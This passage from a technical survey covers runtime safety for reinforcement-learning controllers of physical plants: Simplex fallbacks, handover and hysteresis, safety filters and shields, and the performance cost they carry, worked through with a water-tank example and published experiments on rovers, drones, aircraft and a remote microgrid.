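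In this tank the smaller region reduces the reward very little. Suppose the level is 94, the inflow is 3, and the agent has learned where the boundary lies. With the fast fallback, the agent can take the level to 97, 99 and then 100. With the slow one, it can at best take the level to 96, 98, 99 and then 100, a one-time loss of 3 points of reward. Time spent under the fallback reduces the reward far more. If the old controller holds the tank at 60 where the agent would hold it at 95, the loss is 2,100 points per hour.

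Engineers can prove in advance which states of a real plant are recoverable, or check individual states during operation. Yang, Islam and colleagues prove this for a given fallback with barrier certificates, which are proofs of safety similar to the barrier functions above. To check a state during operation, the decision module simulates the fallback from the predicted state and confirms that the simulation reaches a small set of states already known to be safe. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this is practical for complex plants, but a longer simulation is more sensitive to noise and model errors.

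Designers can also improve the fallback itself. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) proposes backup controllers that keep the plant safe over the largest possible region and return it to normal operation promptly.

### Handing control back

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two rules for ending a takeover. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the plant is back in the safe set. A latched system keeps the fallback in control until a further condition is met, such as an operator's approval. Early Simplex systems disabled the rejected controller until somebody re-enabled it by hand. The Darmstadt rule is unlatched, since the agent resumes when the temperature re-enters its range.

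An unlatched system can switch rapidly between the agent and the fallback. Suppose the tank's agent always tries to raise the inflow, and the fallback lowers it by one step a minute until the tank is draining at 1 point a minute. From level 99, the agent raises the inflow for two minutes, the fallback lowers it for the next two, and the cycle repeats. If control returns to the agent only once the level has fallen to 90, each cycle takes 16 minutes instead of 4.

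| Control returns | Handovers per day | Valve moves per day | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as the agent's action is recoverable | 720 | 1,440 | 99.5 |
| Once the level has fallen to 90 | 180 | 720 | 94.5 |

The reward is higher under the first rule because the reward doesn't count wear on the valve. A gap between the takeover and return thresholds, known as hysteresis, reduces switching but here lowers the reward by 5 percent. Hobbs and colleagues suggest either hysteresis or gradually blending the two controllers' commands near the boundary. In *Global Asymptotic Stability of Nonlinear Systems*, Wintz, Sanfelice and Hespanha switch between a certified and an uncertified controller using hysteresis with two adjustable thresholds, and prove that the plant still converges to its target from any starting state.

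Even a single handover can disturb the plant if the two controllers' commands differ widely. In a PID fallback, the integral term can cause this by accumulating error on standby. Suppose a PID controller with a setpoint of 60 keeps calculating while the agent holds the tank at 95. Its error is −35 every minute, so after an hour the accumulated error is −2,100. With Ki at 0.01, this shifts the command by −21, seven times the largest outflow, and after a takeover the controller would drain the tank well below 60. Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, which continually resets the accumulated error on standby so that the PID command matches the valve's actual position.

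For planned changes, Sha and colleagues run the new controller alongside the old one and switch to it only when its output has settled. The same method also suits returning control to the agent, but an emergency takeover can't wait for the two commands to agree, so the fallback has to be ready at all times.

### Retraining the agent during a takeover

If the agent resumes control unchanged, it may repeat the action that caused the takeover. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use the time under the fallback to retrain it:

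1. The decision module rejects an action that would take the plant out of the recoverable region, and the fallback takes over.
2. At each following step, the agent still proposes an action, which the plant does not receive. A simulator calculates where that action would have led.
3. The learning algorithm gives the action a large penalty if it was unrecoverable and the ordinary reward otherwise, then updates the agent.
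4. The agent regains control when the plant is far enough from the boundary, or when a simulation shows that it would not trigger another takeover soon.

The first experiment used a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The fallback stops the rover, turns it to a safe heading and drives it that way until the agent can resume. If the rover gets too close to an obstacle on the way, the fallback brakes and starts again. When the rover is at full speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 41 centimetres, and the agent regains control at 81 centimetres. Phan and colleagues found that the exact size of the gap between such thresholds made little difference.

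The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and drove for 70,974 steps in total, with one update to the agent at each step. That is an average of about 156 steps per affected run, longer than the original agent's average test run. The researchers then tested the agent without the fallback from 1,000 starting points.

| Agent | Unrecoverable action | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
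| After initial training | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| After about 20,000 updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| After about 50,000 updates | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| After about 71,000 updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates, which concentrated on situations the rover met, helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training. But 8 runs in 1,000 included an unrecoverable action, so the rover still needs the fallback.

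The second experiment simulated an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. The pump's fallback controller stops the insulin. The researchers deliberately undertrained the agent, which triggered a takeover in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test without the fallback, the undertrained agent took an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, and the retrained agent in none.

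On a pendulum task, Phan and colleagues found that agents needed penalties for rejected actions to learn to avoid unrecoverable actions on their own. When tested without the fallback, agents trained only on its replacement actions took unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 runs, while agents trained with penalties never did. Because the test excluded the fallback, it doesn't show how well the agents trained without penalties would have performed with it in place.

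### Checking a plan instead of proving the fallback

Many existing plant controllers work well but have no safety proof. Instead of requiring one, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, run a safety check at every step. (CPS are cyber-physical systems, or machines under computer control.) The agent proposes one action, and the fallback adds a series of actions to follow it. The decision module simulates the whole plan and accepts it only if the plant stays within its limits and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely. Otherwise, the module rejects the agent's action and continues with the last plan it accepted.

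Suppose the tank is at level 95 with an inflow of 2, and the agent proposes to hold the inflow. A working fallback adds two inflow cuts that stop the level at 98, and the module accepts and stores the plan. A minute later the tank is at 97, and the fallback malfunctions and adds no cuts, so the module rejects the new plan and makes the two cuts it stored earlier.

A predictive safety filter keeps a backup plan in the same way, but it also searches for the permitted action nearest to the agent's. Black-Box Simplex only accepts or rejects plans, so any controller can supply them. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system is safe whatever the agent and the fallback do, as long as the first stored plan is safe and the module never accepts an unsafe one. They also prove that the agent stays in control throughout if all its actions are recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one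 exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. A poor fallback therefore doesn't endanger the plant, but it leads to unnecessary rejections.

In the first test, 12 simulated robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The module rejected the agent's plan ten times, and all the robots arrived. No two robots came closer than 1.724 units to each other, and the required minimum was 1.7.

The second test simulated groups of F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle, and Black-Box Simplex had to keep them at least 1,500 feet apart. The fallback controller used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system that its designers had analysed mainly for two aircraft.

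| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were also safe but sent the aircraft on long detours. Black-Box Simplex let them pass closer together and stay nearer their intended routes.

A margin of half a foot is meaningful only because the module's model and the simulated aircraft followed the same equations. In a real plant, the module has to calculate all the states that errors and disturbances could produce. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven robots in about 2 milliseconds, but the range of possible states widened with time because a stored plan, unlike a conventional feedback controller, can't respond to new measurements. This gives the feedback controller an advantage in a long recovery.

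Computing time may also limit the method. The simulation of each aircraft ran 55 times faster than real time. If one computer simulated all 15 aircraft in turn, it could cover only about 7 seconds of flight for each in the 2 seconds between decisions, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. A process plant controller that makes a decision every few minutes has more time to simulate, but engineers still need an accurate model of the plant.

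### Predicting recovery with a learned model

A model can also be learned from the plant's own data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction an error range. The range is wider where there are fewer similar records.

Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent's proposed action were followed by N steps of the fallback controller. It calculates a region of likely states for each step. The shield allows the agent's action only if all these regions lie within the limits and the last lies inside a set where the fallback is known to be safe. Otherwise, the fallback acts.

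Each check has a permitted failure probability, and the guarantee for a whole run adds these up:

probability of a violation in the run ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T

With a permitted probability of one in ten thousand per step, the bound over 1,000 steps is 10 percent. Checking that per-step limit by random simulation would take about 46,000 trials per decision. Goodall avoids this by calculating the regions directly.

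The guarantee assumes that designers supply the fallback and its safe set in advance, that the model's error ranges are correct, and that the predicted states follow a bell-shaped distribution. Goodall tested the last assumption and found that it largely held for balancing a pole on a cart, but in one obstacle course the predictions failed the test at every step from 12 to 20. However, with 5,000 samples, even a small deviation from a bell-shaped distribution can cause a failure.

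By the end of training, the shield prevented all violations in ten simulated tasks, with five training runs on each. Some violations occurred earlier in training, before the model was accurate. The table compares the shield on five tasks with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which had no fallback.

| Task | Return with the shield | Safety with the shield | Return with CPO | Safety with CPO |
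|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 200 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Balance it at a target speed | 31 | 100% | 152 | 98% |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 91 | 100% | −30 | 99.5% |
| Reach a target past an obstacle | 23 | 100% | 15 | 94% |
| Hop forward without falling | 1,000 | 100% | 1,005 | 98% |

On the second task, two shields with exact knowledge of the cart scored only 43 and 65, so the learned model probably accounts for only part of the loss, and the fallback and its safe set may account for more.

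The shield intervened at every step on the hopping robot, so the agent never controlled it. The result still looks best, because the fallback held the robot in place and it earned the full reward for staying upright. Goodall attributes the constant intervention to the difficulty of finding a good fallback and a large enough safe set for this kind of robot. Anyone evaluating a fallback system therefore needs to know how often the agent was in control, as well as the return and the number of violations.

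### When stopping is dangerous

A rover is safe once it has stopped, so braking makes a good fallback. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest ending its recovery in a safe circling pattern. For equipment that is unsafe when it fails, Sha and colleagues provide a separate safety controller that keeps the equipment running in a safe state.

Stopping a system can protect against only one danger. Turning off the insulin pump prevents further doses but can't remove insulin already in the body, so the fallback has to take over early. Turning it off also doesn't protect against high blood sugar, which eventually becomes dangerous if the pump stays off. Phan and colleagues define the recoverable region only by the lower blood sugar limit, although their safe range also has an upper one.

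Chemical plants have similar problems. In the reactor that Bo and colleagues simulated, stopping the coolant when the concentration is high would let the reaction overheat the tank. The fallback therefore has to keep the coolant flowing, which requires pumps, power and a working controller.

In the tank, freezing the valve is safe only if the inflow is already zero or negative. Engineers therefore have to check what physical state a "stop" command produces, and whether the plant can stay in that state, before relying on the command.

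### A fallback in unfamiliar states

A conventional controller may have run a plant safely for twenty years, but only in the states it normally produces. An agent gets more reward by running the plant in other states, often closer to a limit, so the controller's record is weak evidence that it can take over from there.

*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A variable must stay between −3 and 8, and the agent tries to keep it as high as possible. The fallback steers the variable down when it is between 0 and 5, steers it up when it is between −5 and 0, and otherwise leaves its direction unchanged. From normal starting points, the variable stays between −1 and 2. But if the fallback takes over when the variable is at 6 and rising, it lets the variable rise past 8.

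Their method starts with the proven range and extends it when the agent tries to leave. When the agent proposes going to 4, a calculation shows that the fallback can recover from there, so the range grows. At 6 the calculation fails, so the program searches for a short sequence of actions that leads back to the proven range. Two "down" commands are enough, and the program adds them to the fallback. After one more repair, the agent can use the whole range from −1 to 8.

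If the calculation takes too long, the fallback takes over temporarily and the system uses the result later. The method needs models of both the plant and the fallback, which may not exist for older plants. Maderbacher and colleagues point out that many Simplex designs assume the fallback has been verified, and that they lose the guarantee if this assumption is false.

### One faulty sensor for every controller

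The agent, the decision module and the fallback often read the same instruments. If the tank's level sensor sticks at 80, the module accepts a high inflow because there seems to be plenty of room. A fallback that controls the level would rely on the same false reading, so switching to it wouldn't help.

Comparing the level reading with the model's prediction can reveal this fault. With an inflow of 3, the model predicts that the level will rise from 80 to 83 in the next minute, so a reading that stays at 80 is suspicious. The module can then switch to a fallback that doesn't need the level reading, such as one that closes the valve step by step until the inflow is zero. Fault-tolerant variants of Simplex add monitors for physical faults as well as software faults.

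*Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) used a measure of confidence to prevent collisions between model cars in a laboratory, where a camera system had been misjudging their positions. The redesigned system reported the cars correctly at least 99 percent of the time. It also reported how certain each position was, and other software stopped a car when its position was too uncertain. This worked because a model car is safe when stopped, but a reactor still needs cooling when its temperature is uncertain.

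### Operators out of practice

Some plants rely on people as the fallback. At ENEOS, a Japanese energy company, operators can stop the agent. Taking over is harder for operators who rarely run the plant themselves. If operators have to take over once a year and five crews share the work, each crew handles a real takeover about once every five years.

In the tank, an operator who reacts after five minutes can recover from an inflow of 3 only if the level is 82 or lower. If lack of practice doubles the delay to ten minutes, the highest recoverable level falls to 67. A decision module that is still set for a five-minute delay will hand over control too late. None of the experiments above used a human fallback, so they give no estimate of how quickly operators' skills fade.

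Regular practice need not reduce the reward much. Running the tank at 60 points a minute instead of 95 for an hour each month loses 2,100 points, or about 0.05 percent of the month's reward. The exercise also shows whether the conventional controller and its instruments still work. However, if it always starts from calm conditions, operators get no practice with the states in which they are most likely to need the fallback. Engineers can rehearse those states in a simulator and use the measured reaction times to set the takeover threshold.

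## Whether an override lowers the best attainable performance

An agent with an override usually earns less reward than an unrestricted agent, but the override causes only part of the difference. Some of the loss comes from the safety limit itself, which any safe controller would have to respect, and some comes from agents that have not learned to work with their override.

### Three parts of the loss

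In the tank example, the long-run reward per minute is the average level. Four values of this average, given here for a tank without surges, are enough to divide the loss into parts.

| Symbol | Meaning | Tank |
|---|---|---|
| J₀ | the best result with no safety limit | 105 |
| J₁ | the best result of any controller that never breaks the limit | 100 |
| J₂ | the best result of any agent with this particular override | 98 |
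| J₃ | the result of the actual agent with this override | 96 |

The total loss is a telescoping sum, in which the middle values cancel:

J₀ − J₃ = (J₀ − J₁) + (J₁ − J₂) + (J₂ − J₃)
9 = 5 + 2 + 2

Of the 9 points of lost performance, 5 come from the limit itself, 2 from the override's conservatism, and 2 from the agent not having learned to work with the override.

Without a limit, the agent fills the tank to its brim at 105. An exact filter, based on the maximal safe set, lets it hold the level at 100. The override in the table stops the agent at 98 because it allows for surges of 1 point, which never occur. Raising the level from 98 to 99 takes an inflow of 1, and a surge in that minute would bring the level to 100, above the ceiling of 99 for that inflow. An agent that started at 99 with no inflow could stay there, but no agent can reach 99 from a lower level.

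The figure of 96 depends on what happens after a rejection. Suppose the agent was trained without a filter and keeps filling the tank at 1 point a minute toward 105. When the filter rejects the step to 99, a fallback controller drains the tank at 1 point a minute and returns control at 94. The level then falls for four minutes, rises for four, and stands still for one minute at each turn, because the inflow changes by only one point a minute and has to pass through zero. The average over this ten-minute cycle is 96. An agent familiar with this override would stop the inflow at 98 and never trigger it. If the filter made the smallest possible correction instead of calling the fallback, even the agent trained without a filter would stay at 98 and lose no further performance.

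Only a different limit can recover the first 5 points. A more accurate filter can recover the next 2, and better training can recover the last 2. An experiment that compares a filtered agent with an unrestricted one measures only the total loss.

Whether a loss counts as conservatism also depends on how the real plant behaves. If surges of 1 point did occur, the filter that allows for them would be exact, and its loss would be part of the loss caused by the limit itself.

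### A theorem about perfect filters

Oh and colleagues proved that the price of conservatism can be zero, and that training can remove the price of unfamiliarity. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which has two properties in every state of the maximal safe set:

- Whatever the agent proposes, the filter sends the plant an action that keeps it in the set.
- If the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

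The theorem has five main premises:

1. The designers have specified every state that counts as a failure.
2. A perfect filter exists, which requires knowing the maximal safe set, and it acts during both training and use.
3. The plant's transition probabilities and the rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
4. Every training run starts in the maximal safe set.
5. The learning algorithm converges on ordinary decision problems of this kind.

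Under these premises, the plant never leaves the safe set, however bad the agent is, and the algorithm still converges with the filter in place. If an agent's return is within ε of the best attainable with the filter, it is also within ε of the best safe policy's return. In the tank, J₂ would equal J₁ and J₃ would approach it as training continued, but the 5 points lost to the limit would remain.

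Safety follows directly from the definition of the safe set. Convergence still holds, as it does with a shield, because the plant and filter together behave like another plant with fixed probabilities.

The proof of optimality compares two equations for V(s), the best expected return from state s. With the filter in place,

V(s) = max over all actions a of [ r(s, φ(s,a)) + γ × expected V(next state) ]

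where φ(s,a) is the action that reaches the plant when the agent proposes a. For the best safe policy,

V(s) = max over safe actions a of [ r(s,a) + γ × expected V(next state) ]

The first maximum covers exactly the safe actions, because the agent can propose any safe action, the filter leaves safe actions unchanged, and it never sends an unsafe one. The two maxima are therefore equal. With γ below 1, each equation has only one solution, so the best returns are equal too.

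For example, suppose the tank is at level 98 with an inflow of 1 and no surges. Raising the inflow is unsafe, but holding or cutting it is safe. If the filter replaces "raise" with "hold", the agent's three proposals lead to hold, hold and cut, so both safe actions remain available. They also remain available if the filter replaces "raise" with "cut", so the choice of replacement does not affect the best attainable performance. But that performance could fall if the filter also blocked "hold".

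*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already established a related result for shields that limit the probability of a violation. The method tracks a permitted level of risk alongside the plant's state. Every policy the shield allows is safe, and the best of them achieves close to the highest return possible at that level of risk.

### Which plants meet the premises

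The theorem covers only the failures that somebody has written down. If the tank's designers list overflow but forget that rapid valve movements damage the pump, the perfect filter will allow those movements.

Knowing the maximal safe set is the hardest requirement, because calculating it exactly is practical for only a few variables. An approximate filter can be too strict, which lowers the best attainable return, or too lax, which removes the safety guarantee. The same filter can also be too strict in some states and too lax in others. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to games between two robots and describes guarantees for imperfect filters as an open question.

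*ProSh* (2025) gives a partial answer for the weaker requirement of an expected-cost budget d. Its shield relies on a learned estimate of future cost, whose largest error is Δ. If the shield starts with a slightly larger budget, d + 2Δ, the best shielded policy earns at least as much as the best policy that respects d. Its expected cost, however, is only guaranteed to stay below

d + 2Δ + Δ/(1 − γ)

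With d = 0.1, Δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1.12, more than eleven times the intended budget. Designers can start with a smaller budget to keep the cost down, but then they lose the guarantee about the return.

Catalysts lose activity and heat exchangers foul, so a safe set calculated for clean equipment may be too large a year later. Predictable changes are easier to handle because designers can include the time of day or season in the state.

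The plant can usually start in a safe state, since a conventional controller can bring it to normal conditions before the agent takes over. But an unexpectedly large disturbance can later push the plant out of the safe set, and the theorem does not cover what happens after that.

Convergence is a strong assumption. Oh and colleagues give examples of algorithms with convergence proofs, including tabular Q-learning, but these proofs require conditions such as sufficient exploration, which a neural network trained for a limited time may not meet. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so J₃ could remain well below J₂ throughout any practical training run.

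### Two simulated car tasks

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated car with two driven wheels. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the other, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. The first task had 72 measurements and the second had 40, too many to compute an exact safe set for either.

The researchers trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates how safe a state is, and built two filters from them. The value filter checks the network's estimate. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepts the action if the car comes almost to a stop without a violation. A stationary car is safe, so this check is valid even if the learned fallback is poor.

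The two comparison agents were an ordinary agent whose runs ended at the first violation and an agent that used constrained policy optimisation (CPO). Each method had five training runs with different random seeds.

| | Violations during training | Return in the goal task | Return in the circle task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout filter | none | about equal to the ordinary agent | clearly the highest |
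| Value filter | some, but fewer than either unfiltered method | about equal to the ordinary agent | about equal to the ordinary agent |
| CPO | the most in the goal task | lower, but caught up with longer training | very low, but nearly caught up with longer training |

A valid filter only removes options, so it cannot raise the best attainable return. Since agents in the circle task earned more with the filter, the unfiltered agents must have fallen short of the best return they could have reached. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter sped up learning by preventing wasted attempts near the wall.

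These results show that a good filter need not reduce an agent's performance in practice, but they do not test the theorem's claim of optimality, because nobody knows the best safe return in either task and the researchers did not show that the rollout filter allows every safe action. The filter's networks needed 2 million training steps, compared with 100,000 for the agent in the goal task and 150,000 in the circle task. The violation counts cover only the agent's training.

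### When the nearest safe action is the wrong one

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that projection can make a learned policy suboptimal. Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which is also how barrier filters correct actions.

Their first case is Q-learning, where the agent estimates Q, the expected return from taking a given action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. It then picks the action with the highest Q. Take again the tank with a hot feed x and a cold feed y, whose total may not exceed 1, and suppose that

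Q = 10 − 4(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

Q is highest at x = 1 and y = 1, which exceeds the limit. Projection to the nearest safe action reduces both feeds to 0.5 and lowers Q to 8.75. But the hot feed, x, is worth more, so the best safe action is x = 0.8 and y = 0.2, with a Q of 9.2. Projection loses 0.45 compared with that action.

Gros and colleagues fix this by searching only the safe actions for the one with the highest Q-value. The agent must apply the same restriction when it estimates future returns during learning. If its estimates are accurate for all safe actions, the resulting policy is the best safe one.

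This example is consistent with the later theorem because the agent chooses its action as if there were no filter. If it learned the value of each proposal with the filter in place, it would propose (0.8, 0.2), which yields 9.2, instead of (1, 1), which yields 8.75. The loss of 0.45 is part of J₂ − J₃, which training can remove.

Many agents do not search over Q but adjust their policy directly, in the direction that seems to increase the return. This direction is the policy gradient, and projection can bias it. If the agent requests (1, 1) and then raises its request for the hot feed by 0.1, the filter does not deliver 0.1 more. It delivers 0.05 more of the hot feed and 0.05 less of the cold. For a policy that always gives the same action in the same state, Gros and colleagues correct the calculation with a matrix M:

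policy gradient = average of (effect of the parameters on the request) × M × (effect of the executed action on the return)

M removes the part of each change that the filter would cancel. In the example, Q rises by 4 per unit of hot feed and 1 per unit of cold. Multiplying by M changes the direction (4, 1) to (1.5, −1.5), which means more hot feed and less cold. Without M, the update also raises the total request further above the limit, where it has no effect. The same network parameters determine the agent's actions in other states, so this extra change can make those actions worse.

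If the policy chooses actions at random, the repair is simpler and needs no matrix. The algorithm uses the probability of the action the agent requested and the return from the action the plant received.

Gros and colleagues demonstrated this version on a simulated system with two state variables. They did not investigate the size of the loss from an uncorrected projection, which they noted depends on the problem.

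Their result also affects which action an algorithm should record after a correction. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend recording the executed action, but according to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this may better suit algorithms that can learn from any source of data. Algorithms that learn only from their current policy's choices should generally record the requested action, with or without a penalty, because the executed action did not come from that policy.

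### Unsafe requests that look alike

Even with the correct gradient, an agent may fail to reach the optimum. Suppose a filter limits the inflow to 1, and the best inflow is 0.5. Requests for 1.5, 2 and 3 all result in an inflow of 1 and earn the same reward. An agent that requests 2 and tries slightly more or less therefore gets no signal to move towards 0.5.

Markgraf, Sawant, Gros and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They compare training that treats the projection filter as part of the plant, as in the theorem of Oh and colleagues, with training that treats it as the last layer of the agent's policy, as in the gradient with M. They prove that the best attainable return is the same in both cases. Aliasing also affects both. In the second case, this is because M removes exactly the direction the agent would have to move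 to return to the safe region.

The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. A request for 3 is then penalized more than a request for 2, which gives the agent a reason to move towards the safe region. The penalty need not change the best policy, because safe actions incur no penalty. However, random exploration near the boundary triggers penalties, so a large penalty weight can drive the agent away from high-reward states.

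Markgraf and colleagues tested these methods on a pendulum, a quadcopter, a navigation task and a building-control task in which the agent balanced room temperature against electricity cost. As their theory predicts, the two ways of training gave identical results with an algorithm that chooses actions at random. The penalty helped considerably on the pendulum and the quadcopter and slightly in the building, but it slightly reduced the return in the navigation task.

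With an algorithm that does not choose actions at random, treating the filter as part of the plant usually worked better than putting it inside the policy, where several runs failed to converge. Adding penalty terms fixed this and made the second method at least as good as the first, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. Treating the filter as part of the plant is the simpler starting point for engineers who want to keep a standard learning algorithm.

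### Training with the filter or adding it afterwards

Engineers may prefer to train an agent in an unrestricted simulator and add the filter when they install the agent. The agent will then keep proposing actions that the filter rejects. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that most shields of this kind intervene only when the agent is about to take an unsafe action, and may then force it into a poor alternative.

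A controller and a safety filter together can behave in ways that neither would alone. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that reliably bring a system to its target. Once a barrier filter is added, the system may settle at a different point or circle endlessly, much as the tank cycles between 94 and 98. For example, a vehicle may stop in front of an obstacle because the controller pushes it straight ahead while the filter pushes it back. Adjusting the controller and filter together removed such stable resting points in the paper's simulations, but the method applies only to linear systems.

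Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this effect on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. The safety limits cut off the outer 5 percent of the path, so even a perfect safe controller would lose some return, out of a maximum of 250. The agents that trained with a predictive filter were also penalized for corrections and started every run in a safe state.

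| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, small penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty of 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty of 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

Adding the filter to the first agent reduced its return by 21.9 points. The best agent trained with the filter recovered 13.9 of these points, which is a rough estimate of how much the first agent lost because it hadn't trained with the filter. The other 8 points combine the loss from obeying the safety limit and the loss from the filter overriding safe actions. These estimates are uncertain because returns varied by about 14 to 17 points between seeds and starting positions. Another unfiltered agent, with a smaller violation penalty, reached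 229.0. Measured against that agent, the remaining loss would be about 15 points instead of 8.

A simple penalty for violations recovered 10.1 points without any filter during training. This may be good enough if the agent trains only in a simulator, but it would not be on a real plant, because the agent spent two-thirds of its training in violation.

Training with the filter also halved the rate at which the drone's commands changed, which on a valve would mean less wear. Each training step took about five times as long, but the agents needed far fewer steps. In flights with a real drone, the best agent trained with the filter scored 316.1, compared with 263.5 for the agent with no penalty and 311.7 for one trained with a violation penalty. Here too, the filter had only a small advantage over a well-chosen penalty.

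The effect was larger in a game that Wu and colleagues used, in which one simulated four-legged robot tries to get past another. An agent trained with the filter won 77.5 percent of its games. The best agent trained without it won 68.1 percent, but only 46.0 percent when the researchers added the same filter after training. Wu and colleagues attribute such drops to frequent interventions against agents that keep proposing unsafe moves. However, adding the filter after training raised the win rate of the weakest agent, which used CPO, from 22.3 to 30.6 percent. A safety violation loses the game immediately, so preventing violations can win games. Even the agent trained with the filter broke a safety rule in about 12 percent of games.

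Comparisons like these can easily favour the safe method. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to reproduce earlier studies from their original code. Some of those studies had given only the safe agents easier starting states, tuned only the safe method, or made the ordinary agents continue training after a crash. When Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all of the reported improvements disappeared. The drone study also changed the starting states for some agents, but it tested that change separately and evaluated all agents from the same states.

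Hamilton and colleagues then trained 880 agents of their own, with ten random seeds for each configuration, and tested them with and without an override. They concluded that training with an override always carries a risk of dependence. This dependence can be severe. In the drone task, the best agent's return fell from 214.1 to 31.2 without the filter. A correction penalty of 10 prevented the drop in return, but the agent still broke the limits when the filter was off. Operators therefore need to switch off the agent if a plant's filter is out of service.

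## Measured costs in simulated plants

Most of the experiments so far used robots, cars and drones. A simulated industrial plant is a more relevant test because it has slow equipment, many operating rules and a conventional controller to beat. Process plants also have stricter safety requirements than constrained training can meet. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, they typically must stay within their limits at every step, in training as well as in use.

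### Shields for a village power grid

*Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a small grid for a village with no connection to the main network. The team comes from the research institute of Hydro-Québec, a Canadian electricity company, and from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The grid has a wind turbine that can supply up to 400 kW, two 400 kW fuel generators and a battery that stores 672 kWh. Village demand varies between 180 and 540 kW. The simulation uses a year of demand and wind records from real remote grids.

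Every minute the agent makes two choices. It can start a generator, stop one or leave them as they are, and it sets how much power the battery absorbs or delivers. It sees forecasts of demand and wind for the next 7.5 hours. Its reward is

reward = −(litres of fuel + α × battery wear)

where the operator chooses α.

A single shield for all the grid's rules would be hard to design and check, so Nekoei and colleagues built one shield for each piece of equipment and more shields for the rules that involve several pieces.

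| Shield | Rules it enforces |
|---|---|
| Battery | charge between 10 and 90 percent, or down to 5 percent in an emergency |
| Each generator | 3-minute warm-up, 5-minute cool-down, at least 30 minutes of running, output of 120 to 400 kW (440 in an emergency), average output over the last 48 hours of operation at most 70 percent of the rating |
| Both generators | fixed order of starting and stopping, equal load as a percentage of rating |
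| Whole grid | supply equals demand every minute, wind before fuel |

The wind turbine has no rules of its own. Before a higher shield issues a command, it simulates how the shields below it will respond. For example, if the simulation shows that the 48-hour average prevents the generators from covering the demand, the grid shield draws the rest from the battery. The fixed starting order also lets the grid's existing control rules take over from the agent at any time.

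### The nine-minute recovery check

Most of these shields only have to clip a number to its permitted range. Stopping a generator is harder to judge, because a generator that has begun to cool down cannot deliver full power again for eight minutes. If the only running generator starts to cool down just as the wind stops and demand is 540 kW, the battery has to supply all of that demand for five minutes, then 440 kW for three more while the generator warms up at 100 kW. With losses, that takes about 70 kWh, a tenth of the battery's capacity. If the battery holds less than that above its emergency floor, the village loses power.

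Before carrying out a generator command, the grid shield runs a recovery check:

1. It simulates the proposed command, followed by eight minutes of trying to start the generators.
2. In a worst-case simulation, demand rises towards its historical maximum and wind falls towards its minimum, both at the fastest rates on record, while the agent drains the battery as fast as it can. The equipment may use its emergency reserves.
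3. In another simulation, demand and wind stay constant but the reserves are off limits.
4. If either simulation ends in a shortage, the shield replaces the command with the least different one that passes. "Stop" becomes "leave as is" or, if necessary, "start".

The worst-case simulation provides the guarantee, while the constant simulation saves the reserves for real emergencies. Neither uses the forecasts, so a bad forecast cannot cause a blackout. This works like a Simplex system whose fallback controller keeps trying to start the generators. A full step, including the simulations, takes less than 0.05 seconds on a standard processor.

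### What the shielded agents saved

Nekoei and colleagues trained agents from ten random seeds for 100,000 one-minute steps each, or about 69 days of simulated operation. They tested the agents on the first ten days of every month from February to November, 100 days in all. The main baseline reproduces a control rule now used in industry. The rule always keeps one generator running and starts the other after the first has been above 90 percent of its available power for five minutes. It charges the battery to 90 percent, using only surplus wind power, and then discharges it to 10 percent.

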